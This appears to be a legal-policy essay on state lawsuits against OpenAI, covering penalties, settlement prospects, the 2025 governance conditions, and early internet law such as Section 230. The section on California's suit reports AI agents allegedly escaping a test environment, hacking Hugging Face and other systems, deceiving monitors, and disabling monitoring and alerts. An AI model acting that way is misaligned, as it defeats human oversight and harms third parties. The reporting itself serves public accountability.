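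In December 2024 Rayfield's predecessor published guidance explaining that Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act applies to AI even though the Act doesn't mention AI (Oregon Department of Justice, *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company*, 2024). The guidance created no new duties, but OpenAI can hardly claim that the law took it by surprise, and the state can cite the guidance to argue that any violations were wilful.

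### Counting violations

Civil penalties depend heavily on what a court counts as one violation. The number of violations could be the number of advertisements, the number of people who saw them or the number of people who used the product. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, tens of thousands of them under 13. The lowest figures that fit this description are two million and 20,000. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 per violation, the possible penalties look like this:

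| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| One misleading advertisement | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each user in Florida | 2,000,000 | $20 billion |

If OpenAI loses, it could therefore owe anything from a trivial sum to a ruinous one. The penalties per violation are only maximums, and judges often set a much lower amount for each when there are many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual company communications as violations but set the penalty at only $1,250 for each. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines also limits the total.

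Oregon's law allows up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, so 81,400 violations at the maximum would cost OpenAI as much as the damages the state is claiming. Far more Oregonians than that use ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether an Oregon court would count each user as a violation, especially adults who were never in any danger. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports demands of up to $50,000 per violation in the October suits, and each state has its own statute.

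OpenAI's total legal exposure has led some people to discuss bankruptcy. The blog post *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counted around 80 suits against the company by injured people and states, plus 29 over copyright, and argued that any lawyer would have to consider bankruptcy. This seems premature, since Florida itself puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion and no state has yet won a judgment against it. For now, the large potential penalties matter more as a threat in negotiations, because a company cannot tell in advance how a judge will count violations.

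### One safety claim in different courts

Courts could disagree about the slogan that Florida quotes, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". One judge could find it true because "helps" means only that the protections reduce the danger, and a chatbot that directs most distressed teenagers to an adult or a crisis service does that. Another could find "by default" misleading because a 13-year-old with an account registered to an adult may not get the protections at all. A third could leave it to a jury to decide whether a chatbot that offers a crisis resource in 74% of tests is what parents understand by "safe".

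OpenAI made the claim before it launched ChatGPT for Teens, so a court might find the same words misleading in spring 2026 but accurate by the winter. The states also have different evidence. Florida filed its complaint months before Common Sense Media published the tests that Oregon relies on.

No court could resolve all of these differences, because each state's highest court has the final word on that state's consumer law. OpenAI could lose in Iowa and win in Idaho over the same sentence without either court being wrong. The US Supreme Court could decide only federal questions, such as whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words or whether Section 230, the federal immunity for online content, covers them. A ruling for OpenAI on either question could weaken many of the suits at once.

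If OpenAI wins in one state, other states can continue their suits because they were not parties to that case, but if it loses, they will use the evidence, and some courts may not let it dispute the same facts again. OpenAI therefore has reason to comply everywhere with the strictest likely ruling, or to settle with all the states together.

### A national standard by settlement

Meta settled with states in August 2026 over harm to young users of its platforms, and Bernard and Hendrix suggest that this may have encouraged attorneys general to go after other technology companies. Chat GPT Is Eating the World values the settlement at $16.7 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* says the states' approach won $942 million from Meta. The two figures may cover different parts of the litigation.

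A settlement with OpenAI could work similarly. A few attorneys general would negotiate a single text with the company, and each participating state would file it in its own court for a judge to approve. Other states could join even if they had never sued. OpenAI would have to make the promised changes only in the participating states, but it would probably find one version of ChatGPT easier to maintain than several. Parents in the other states would then get the same protections, although their own officials could not enforce them.

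The wording would need to be more precise than in most of the current demands. A promise to "keep teens safe" would lead to another argument like the one over the slogan. The states could instead require OpenAI to pass specific tests, like those of Common Sense Media, and name an independent group to run them. They could specify how quickly a parent must receive an alert, and what happens when a user with an adult account says she is 13. The tests would have to change over time, or OpenAI could train its models to pass them without improving anything else.

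Child safety would be the easiest part to agree on, since OpenAI already offers parental controls and both Republican and Democratic attorneys general want them to work. Iowa's claim about autonomous agents would be harder, because OpenAI has more to lose from outside control over its research than from better age checks. It might pay the other states a lot of money to have that claim dropped, and the states' outside lawyers would have little reason to object if their fee depended on the size of the payment.

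None of this would bind Google, Anthropic or other developers, and the states would need to bring a new case against each one that refused to follow the same terms.

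## California and Delaware on OpenAI's structure and testing

Most of the states suing OpenAI object to how the released ChatGPT behaves toward users. California and Delaware have gone further and addressed the company's internal operations. In October 2025 their attorneys general obtained conditions on who controls OpenAI and who can halt its models. In November 2026 California sued over experiments OpenAI had run on models it had not yet released.

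### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a commercial subsidiary, which it controlled, to raise money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand the business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have kept a minority of the shares and paid for charitable work in health care, education and science.

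An ordinary company can usually reorganise like this without involving a state attorney general. A charity has no owners who could sue if its directors gave up control for too little in return, so the law gives the attorney general that role. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises any charity that does business or holds assets in the state, even one incorporated elsewhere.

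Either official could have challenged the plan in court. OpenAI was raising money at a reported valuation of $340 billion, and investors would have been wary of a company whose ownership a judge might undo. OpenAI therefore needed the states not to object, which gave them more leverage than they would have in a typical lawsuit.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to assess the deal. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, the company announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general and OpenAI negotiated the remaining terms over the next five months.

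### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains these main conditions:

- **Nonprofit control.** The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- **The safety committee.** A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of its board meetings.
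- **Directors' duties.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- **Information.** Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or any material weakening of its rights. Bonta can hire experts to examine such a change at the nonprofit's expense.

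Delaware obtained similar terms on control, the committee and directors' duties, along with advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The condition on directors' duties uses corporate law to support charity law. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against the public interest, so they can normally let a profitable release outweigh a moderate risk to the public. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation now forbids its directors from doing this on safety questions.

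OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, a condition that had little to do with safety. The memorandum mentions the jobs and tax revenue it brings, and Bonta listed the commitment among his achievements in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). An official who wants a company to stay and grow has some reason to treat it leniently, although Bonta sued OpenAI a year later.

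In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the original plan, called the result a substantial improvement but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The campaigners considered the safety committee's approval rights the most important gain, but noted that an unpublished 2024 document defines part of the committee's powers.

They also found several weaknesses in the nonprofit's control. Other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The nonprofit and company boards initially had the same members except for Kolter, and OpenAI had a year to add one more director who served only the nonprofit. Directors who sit on both boards would have to discipline themselves. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold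 within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to favour speed.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His criticism was about OpenAI's record, which a better legal structure cannot change; it only gives directors the power to act differently if they want to.

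Under the new structure, the public also lost OpenAI's earlier promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI itself. The company still has to publish its charter, which commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. Not For Private Gain points out that this commitment isn't in the certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company.

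### Who can enforce the conditions

The memorandum binds OpenAI and California's attorney general but sets no penalty for a breach. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves any dispute between them. Users, employees and companies harmed by OpenAI's models are not parties, so they probably cannot sue under it. Delaware's attorney general enforces her own agreement with OpenAI and can also act under her state's charity law.

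| Condition | Who can act if OpenAI fails to meet it |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and removes company directors | The nonprofit's board; either attorney general, if that board neglects its duty |
| The safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The nonprofit, through its contract with the company; either attorney general, if the committee neglects its duty |
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety | The nonprofit, by removing them; either attorney general, under the agreements |
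| Regular meetings and 21 days' notice | California's attorney general |
| Advance notice of significant governance changes | Delaware's attorney general, and California's for the changes its memorandum lists |

The information rights are the easiest to enforce because a court can check whether a meeting took place or a notice arrived. Proving that the safety committee should have stopped a particular model would be much harder. The committee could answer that it had considered the risk and reached a different view, and courts rarely second-guess directors who have done so in good faith.

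The agreement with California has no end date, and OpenAI cannot leave it without the attorney general's written consent. It should therefore last longer than the FTC's order against Rytr, which new commissioners cancelled after a year. But the nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board could give up. The attorney general would get 21 days' notice and might have to go to court to prevent it.

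Charity law gives an attorney general no say in whether other frontier developers keep a safety committee or how much power they give it. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation without a charity above it. Even at OpenAI, the states obtained most of their conditions because the company wanted to restructure, which may not happen again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

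In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21 and does not dispute these facts. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

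Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents working together. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint counts about 700 attacking agents and about 17,600 hostile actions.

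The state alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen this. It says the company knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

California also accuses OpenAI of deliberately omitting or removing safeguards from its models during experiments. On its own, this is the weakest of the accusations, because a test of whether a model can hack a computer is useless if the model has been trained to refuse. Testing without those safeguards makes containment and monitoring more important, and the state's case is much stronger there. OpenAI learned about a two-day attack from the victim, so it was not monitoring the test closely enough.

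The complaint describes the attack as one of many incidents. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. Agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The state says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

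That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what each incident involved. An agent that briefly visits a forbidden website and one that breaks into a hospital database could both count as a loss of control. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI says most cases were of low severity, with little or no impact. If so, a full list of the incidents would help the company.

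The two sides disagree about why the state lacks such a list. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes it as part of a wider investigation into incidents caused by the company's models. According to the complaint, OpenAI provided only some public information, its blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

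Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving that subpoena, a short time for a large company to search its records. He could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena first. Suing lets him use discovery, in which a judge can punish a party for withholding evidence, but it also lets OpenAI argue that the whole case has no legal basis before handing over much more evidence.

The dispute suggests that the information rights from 2025 have limited value. OpenAI had promised Bonta's office regular meetings and timely information about its operations. A year later, his lawyers complained that they could not find out how many incidents had occurred. The memorandum entitles the state to meetings but lists no technical records that OpenAI must produce.

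### The unfair competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state can win by proving any one of the three. Legislators wrote the law broadly so that it would cover new kinds of misconduct, according to the *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*.

A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state must identify statements OpenAI made and show that ordinary people would understand them in a way that was misleading. It alleges that the company promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, and assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control. Boone quotes Bonta's reply that OpenAI trained models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior".

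The complaint alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks. If internal records confirm that, the state will have a straightforward case that the company's practices didn't match its statements. OpenAI could answer that it has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, as the complaint itself says, and that a reader who knew this might not have taken its promises as a guarantee. But a general warning that a technology is dangerous doesn't correct a specific claim about how the company monitors its own tests.

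California's courts disagree on how to decide whether a practice is unfair to consumers. Some weigh its harm against its benefits, while others require the plaintiff to tie the practice to a policy that legislators have already adopted. The first approach suits the state better. Testing powerful models has obvious benefits, including for safety, but OpenAI would have to explain why it could not have gained those benefits with better containment. Under the second approach, the state would need to point to an existing policy, such as the laws against hacking.

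The state could also argue that OpenAI's testing was unlawful because it created a public nuisance, which would make its two claims overlap. A legal nonprofit's own suit instead alleges that the attack broke California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny. Hacking offences generally require knowingly accessing a computer without permission, and it is unclear whether OpenAI "knew" what its agents were doing if nobody at the company had noticed.

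### Public nuisance applied to an experiment

Governments have traditionally used public nuisance law against blocked roads, foul smells and polluted rivers. The state's case is stronger on some elements of California's version than on others.

The state has to show a harmful condition, meaning something that harms health or interferes with people's use of property or enjoyment of life. A cyberattack interferes with the victim's use of its own computers. California also points to greater dangers, and *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) lists power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions among the targets the state fears could be attacked. But no OpenAI agent is known to have shut down any of these, and a judge will want more evidence than a list of vulnerable targets.

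To be a public nuisance, a condition must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Hugging Face is one company and could bring its own lawsuit, so the complaint argues that a future incident could put at risk any product or service that uses a computer or the internet. This argument would easily satisfy the requirement, but it would also make almost any serious security failure a public nuisance. A narrower argument would be that many people rely on Hugging Face and the other services the agents attacked.

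To decide whether an interference is substantial and unreasonable, a court compares the seriousness of the harm with the value of the conduct. It would probably not condemn advanced AI testing in general, but it could find it unreasonable to run a particular test without adequate containment if better containment was available and affordable.

**Responsibility.** The state must show that OpenAI created the condition or helped create it, and that its conduct was a substantial cause of the harm. This is the state's strongest element because OpenAI built the models, chose the tests and ran the computers, and no customer gave the agents a harmful instruction.

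The state's best precedent is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court upheld most of a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million. The ruling binds the San Francisco trial court. California similarly accuses OpenAI of reassuring the public while knowing about a danger.

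The comparison is weaker on the remedy. Lead paint stays on the walls until somebody removes it, but the attack on Hugging Face ended within days. A court can order the abatement, or removal, of a nuisance only if there is something left to remove. California therefore has to persuade the judge that the nuisance is the way OpenAI tests its models, and that OpenAI has continued to test them that way. Boone reports one piece of evidence for this. In early October, more than two months after the attack, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

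### What the state wants

California is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, abate the nuisance, pay civil penalties and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. Barmann reports that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted only the 80 losses of control, OpenAI's company and its nonprofit could owe up to $200,000 each, a negligible sum for either. Counting all 17,600 hostile actions would raise the maximum to $44 million each. The total could be far higher if the judge counted every person OpenAI misled about its safeguards.

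A penalty against the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would leave it less money for charitable projects, even though Bonta is responsible for protecting charitable assets in California. A judge could avoid this by putting most of the financial burden on the company, although the foundation's shares would still lose some value.

Profits will be hard to calculate because OpenAI was not selling the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face. The state might argue that careless testing let the company release later products sooner. It would then have to estimate how much longer careful testing would have taken and how much OpenAI earned during that time.

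The order to change OpenAI's practices is therefore the most important part of the case. The judge could require outside monitoring of tests, prompt reports to the state or a stronger separation between test systems and the internet. Like Florida's request for an injunction on model development, this could involve a judge in technical decisions for years. California's request is easier to justify because it follows from a known failure in testing. It could also produce a narrower order, letting OpenAI continue training if it meets conditions on containment and monitoring.

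### Why California did not rely on its own AI law

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report major incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, as DLA Piper's *The State AG Dispatch* (2025) explains. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Yet the complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute. State lawyers could still use a breach of SB 53 as evidence of an unlawful practice, but they have not made it a separate claim.

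According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers that omission a mistake. As passed in 2025, the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state could have tried to fit the attack into that category, but much of the case would then have been about definitions.

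Another part of SB 53 seems to fit better. A large developer can face penalties for failing to follow its own published safety framework, and California accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its framework on monitoring. The state may have left this claim out because SB 53 allows only penalties for such a breach, while the older laws also let a judge order changes. No court had interpreted SB 53 either, whereas lawyers can cite decades of decisions on unfair competition. The older laws, which apply generally, might also survive if Congress passed one of the bills that would override SB 53. The state can still ask to add an SB 53 claim.

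The choice has a political drawback, because OpenAI can argue that Bonta is now asking a judge to impose duties that the state's elected leaders considered and rejected. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have required developers to put safeguards in place before training the largest models. Its milder successor, SB 53, lost liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

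That gives the judge good reason to be careful about the remedy, but little reason to dismiss the case. When a legislature declines to pass special rules for an industry, the general rules still apply, just as a paint company is still subject to nuisance law after a bill on paint fails.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI asked California in August, a month after the attack, to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed. Bonta had not yet announced his formal investigation, so the attack and its publicity probably mattered more than fear of this particular lawsuit. A company in OpenAI's position also has an interest in rules that bind its competitors.

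As of early December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he had been preparing to enforce California's AI laws and planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has responded to the suit publicly but does not appear to have answered it in court. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting misalignment, which here means agents acting against the company's instructions or goals.

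OpenAI is right that other companies have the same problem. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also said that their models carried out similar attacks, according to Bot Mutiny. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the evaluation group METR has told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or simply instruct the models to behave. If nobody in the industry knows how to contain these models reliably, it is harder to call OpenAI's methods unreasonable by comparison.

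However, an entire industry can be careless, so courts do not have to accept its usual practice as good enough. If no developer can run a test safely, a judge may conclude that none should run it while connected to systems that could reach the internet. The comparison is also no defense to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own monitoring.

Bonta may also take action against other developers. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reports that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Without waiting for Bonta, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in one suit on November 12 under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports of thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of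 control across several companies. One of its examples is a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

The nonprofits' suit would avoid singling out OpenAI, because one order could bind five developers. But the nonprofits, unlike Bonta, must show that they lost money or property. They may argue that they had to spend money responding to the companies' conduct, an argument the California Supreme Court has accepted in some circumstances.

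OpenAI also argues that it has been open about its failures. Much of California's evidence comes from the company's own disclosures, including its admission about the 80 incidents and the October report on disabled monitoring. Boone reports that the complaint also uses OpenAI's published research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This creates a problem for regulators, because other developers may conclude that they should publish less. A law requiring all developers to report such incidents would reduce the incentive to stay silent, because they would be penalized for that too.

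### How this differs from a case about a product

The suits over ChatGPT involve people who used the product, while the agents' victims in California's case had not signed up for anything. OpenAI therefore cannot argue that Hugging Face misused its model, ignored a warning or accepted its terms of service. Causation should also be much easier to prove, because no gunman or troubled teenager made a decision between the model's output and the harm.

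OpenAI's usual free-speech defences would also be weaker, because breaking into a computer is conduct, even when an agent does it by writing text and code. Section 230, the federal immunity for online content, has little relevance when a company's own agents carry out an attack.

Product liability and consumer law, however, fit badly here because they mostly deal with products on the market, and nobody had bought the experimental models. This is probably why California added public nuisance, which protects people who have no relationship with the defendant. Florida also included nuisance in its suit, but that suit is about ChatGPT (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

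A product case also concerns a version the company has already released and may have replaced, whereas California is challenging a process that OpenAI will use on every future model. As with Iowa's claim about autonomous agents, a loss could force the company to change how it tests, which would give an advantage to any competitors not under a similar order.

California has a better claim to impose such an order than other states would, because OpenAI is headquartered there and promised in 2025 to stay. Bonta can argue that he is regulating a business in his own state that endangers the public, as a state would regulate a chemical plant whose smoke drifts across the border. OpenAI could move its testing elsewhere, but an order against the company itself could still apply to what it did in another state.

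If this lawsuit fails, Bonta can still enforce the 2025 agreement separately, because it states that it does not affect either side's rights in other litigation. OpenAI promised to keep reducing risks to "teens and others" from developing and releasing its models, and its safety committee has authority over both. That promise is too vague to settle much in court, but Bonta could ask what the committee knew about the tests before July 2026 and whether it used its power to require better safeguards. If its members saw warnings and did nothing for commercial reasons, he could accuse them of breaching their duties to the charity.

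## The early internet

Courts and enforcement agencies also wrote the first rules for the commercial internet, using laws older than the technology. In the 1990s, New York judges disagreed about whether online services were responsible for their users' posts, and Congress settled the question nationally in less than nine months. But when the FTC began to police websites' use of personal data, also in the 1990s, Congress left most of the work to the agency and the states, which have done it largely through settlements.

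### Two rulings on users' posts

Under libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for a false and damaging statement as if it had written it. A distributor such as a bookshop or library is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the libel. In 1959 the Supreme Court explained that booksellers need this protection because, if they were liable for every book, they would stock only the ones they had inspected. In the early 1990s it was unclear whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a bookshop.

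CompuServe, one of the two leading services, offered its members more than 150 forums. One carried Rumorville, a newsletter about broadcast journalism that an outside firm wrote and uploaded without CompuServe reviewing it first. The owners of a competitor called Skuttlebut sued CompuServe because Rumorville had called their business a "start-up scam". In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial judge in New York compared the service to a library. CompuServe won without a trial because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew about the statements. Godwin, writing for users of such services, thought the decision might become a model for other courts.

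CompuServe's main competitor, Prodigy, advertised itself as a service for families. It had rules about content, software that screened for offensive words, and "board leaders" who could delete posts. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million.

On May 24, 1995, a state trial judge on Long Island held that Prodigy was a publisher. He agreed with *Cubby* that online services should generally count as distributors, but thought Prodigy was different because it had promised to control content and then did so. Prodigy objected that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. The judge answered that Prodigy's control was editorial even though it was incomplete, according to the opinion reprinted in Seltzer's *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*.

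Together, the two rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate. A service that deleted some abusive posts risked liability for every libel it missed, but it could avoid that risk by deleting nothing, as long as it didn't know about the libel. The judge in the Prodigy case had considered this objection and expected customers to pay enough for a moderated service to cover the extra risk. That expectation was optimistic, because Prodigy had about two million subscribers and Stratton Oakmont alone was demanding the equivalent of $100 per subscriber.

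The Prodigy ruling was also a weak precedent because it came from a trial court, and it did not decide whether the posts were false. Stratton Oakmont's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. The firm dropped its suit in October 1995 and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to overturn the ruling, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*. But in December the court refused to reopen the matter, according to Samson's *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. et al. v. Prodigy Services Company, et al*, so the ruling stood without an appeals court ever reviewing it.

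### How Congress overruled a trial judge

Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman from California, used both services and read about the Prodigy ruling. He and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, wrote an amendment to reverse it. On August 4, 1995, ten weeks after the ruling, Cox told the House that the law created a "massive disincentive" for the companies best able to keep offensive material away from children. The Congressional Record (1995) shows that nobody claimed the time set aside for opponents. The House approved the amendment 420 to 4.

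The amendment became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed in February 1996 as part of a much larger telecommunications law. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's posts, and it protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. It does not affect federal criminal law or copyright, but it overrides inconsistent state law, so no state court could revive the Prodigy rule. The negotiators' official report, reproduced in Goldman's *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, names Prodigy as a decision the section was meant in part to "overrule".

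A single trial ruling that nobody had appealed therefore led to a national law, but it explains the content of Section 230 better than it explains why Congress acted so quickly. In June 1995 the Senate had voted 84 to 16 for a proposal by Senator James Exon to make it a crime to put "indecent" material online where children could see it. House members who thought this would damage the internet needed another way to show that they wanted to protect children. In his history of the law, Cox (2020) writes in one place that he decided to draft an alternative after studying Exon's bill, and in another that the Prodigy decision moved him to act.

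The amendment also had an easy route through Congress. It was part of a bill that made the first major overhaul of telecommunications law in sixty years, and telephone, cable and broadcasting companies had spent heavily to influence that bill. They had made nearly $40 million in political contributions over the previous decade, according to figures one member read into the record. But Cox says no internet company contacted him about his amendment. When the House and Senate negotiated the final text, they avoided a fight by including both his provision and Exon's. The Supreme Court struck down Exon's ban on indecent material in 1997, leaving Section 230 in place.

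New York's courts might have fixed the problem themselves, but more slowly. In December 1998 a state appeals court rejected the Prodigy ruling's reasoning in a case about a teenager whose name an impostor had used to send obscene messages. According to FindLaw's *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Company*, the judges compared Prodigy to a telephone company. They thought it unfair to punish a company for doing poorly what it had no duty to do. They also had evidence that, months before the posts about Stratton Oakmont appeared, Prodigy had given up the kind of editorial control described in the 1995 ruling. They relied on ordinary state law, without needing Section 230. New York's highest court affirmed the result a year later in *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Co*.

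Congress had therefore overturned a rule that New York would probably have abandoned. Without Section 230, however, online services would have waited more than three and a half years for the first of these decisions, which applied only in New York. The constitutional right to free speech might have protected them in other states, but according to *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2021), this protection is probably narrower than the immunity Congress created.

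### *Zeran* and the broad reading

In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone advertised T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack on America Online (AOL). Buyers were to call "Ken" at a Seattle number that belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. He received death threats, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL promised to remove the post, but more appeared over the following days.

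Zeran sued AOL for responding too slowly. He argued that Section 230 only stopped courts from treating services as publishers, and that AOL could still be liable as a distributor because he had told it about the posts. This was essentially the rule the judge had applied to CompuServe.

In November 1997 a federal appeals court in Virginia rejected this argument. It was the first federal appeals court to interpret Section 230, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content* (1997). The judges reasoned that if a complaint made a service liable, anyone could get a post removed by complaining, since the service would risk nothing by deleting it. A service that looked for harmful posts would also become liable for those it found, because it would then know about them.

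AOL therefore had more protection in 1997 than CompuServe had in 1991. The negotiators in Congress had worried about companies that faced liability because they moderated. *Zeran* also protected companies that learned about a harmful post and left it up. The statute's broad wording supports that result, but the judges were too quick to treat liability after a complaint as unworkable. In 1998 Congress passed a copyright law that generally protects online services only if they remove infringing material once the owner notifies them. That system has led to wrongful removals, as the judges would have predicted, but online services still host huge amounts of material from their users.

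The decision left Zeran with nobody to sue over the posts themselves because, he said, AOL had kept too few records to identify whoever wrote them. The ruling bound federal courts in only five states, but Seltzer notes that other courts almost universally followed it. Section 230 is still in force thirty years after it passed, though Congress narrowed it in 2018 to allow more lawsuits over sex trafficking, after a court relied on it to dismiss claims against the classified-advertising site Backpage.

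### GeoCities and privacy by settlement

The FTC announced its first internet privacy case in August 1998, against GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages for more than two million members. New members had to complete a form that included optional questions about income, education and marital status. According to the FTC, GeoCities said it would not release the optional answers without permission, but marketers obtained them and used them to target members. The agency also alleged that GeoCities told children it ran a club for them, when outsiders ran the club and kept the children's information.

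No general privacy law banned this, so the FTC called it deception under Section 5. GeoCities settled without admitting a violation. It agreed to post a clear privacy notice, stop misrepresenting how it used personal data, get parents' consent before collecting information from children 12 and under, and let existing members have their data deleted. Any later violation of the order could cost it $11,000. The head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau called the case "a message to all Internet marketers", although the order bound only GeoCities.

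When the FTC made the order final in early 1999, Orson Swindle, one of the four commissioners, voted for it but warned that he would not necessarily support a law or regulation imposing the same requirements on other websites.

The case also had a flaw similar to the one in the Prodigy ruling. A company that promised users privacy could face a deception claim if it broke the promise, so it was legally safer to promise nothing. California reduced this problem in 2004, when a state law began requiring commercial websites that collected Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy. But a company could still protect itself by writing a vague policy or admitting in small print that it shared almost everything.

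### Whether settlements can work as law

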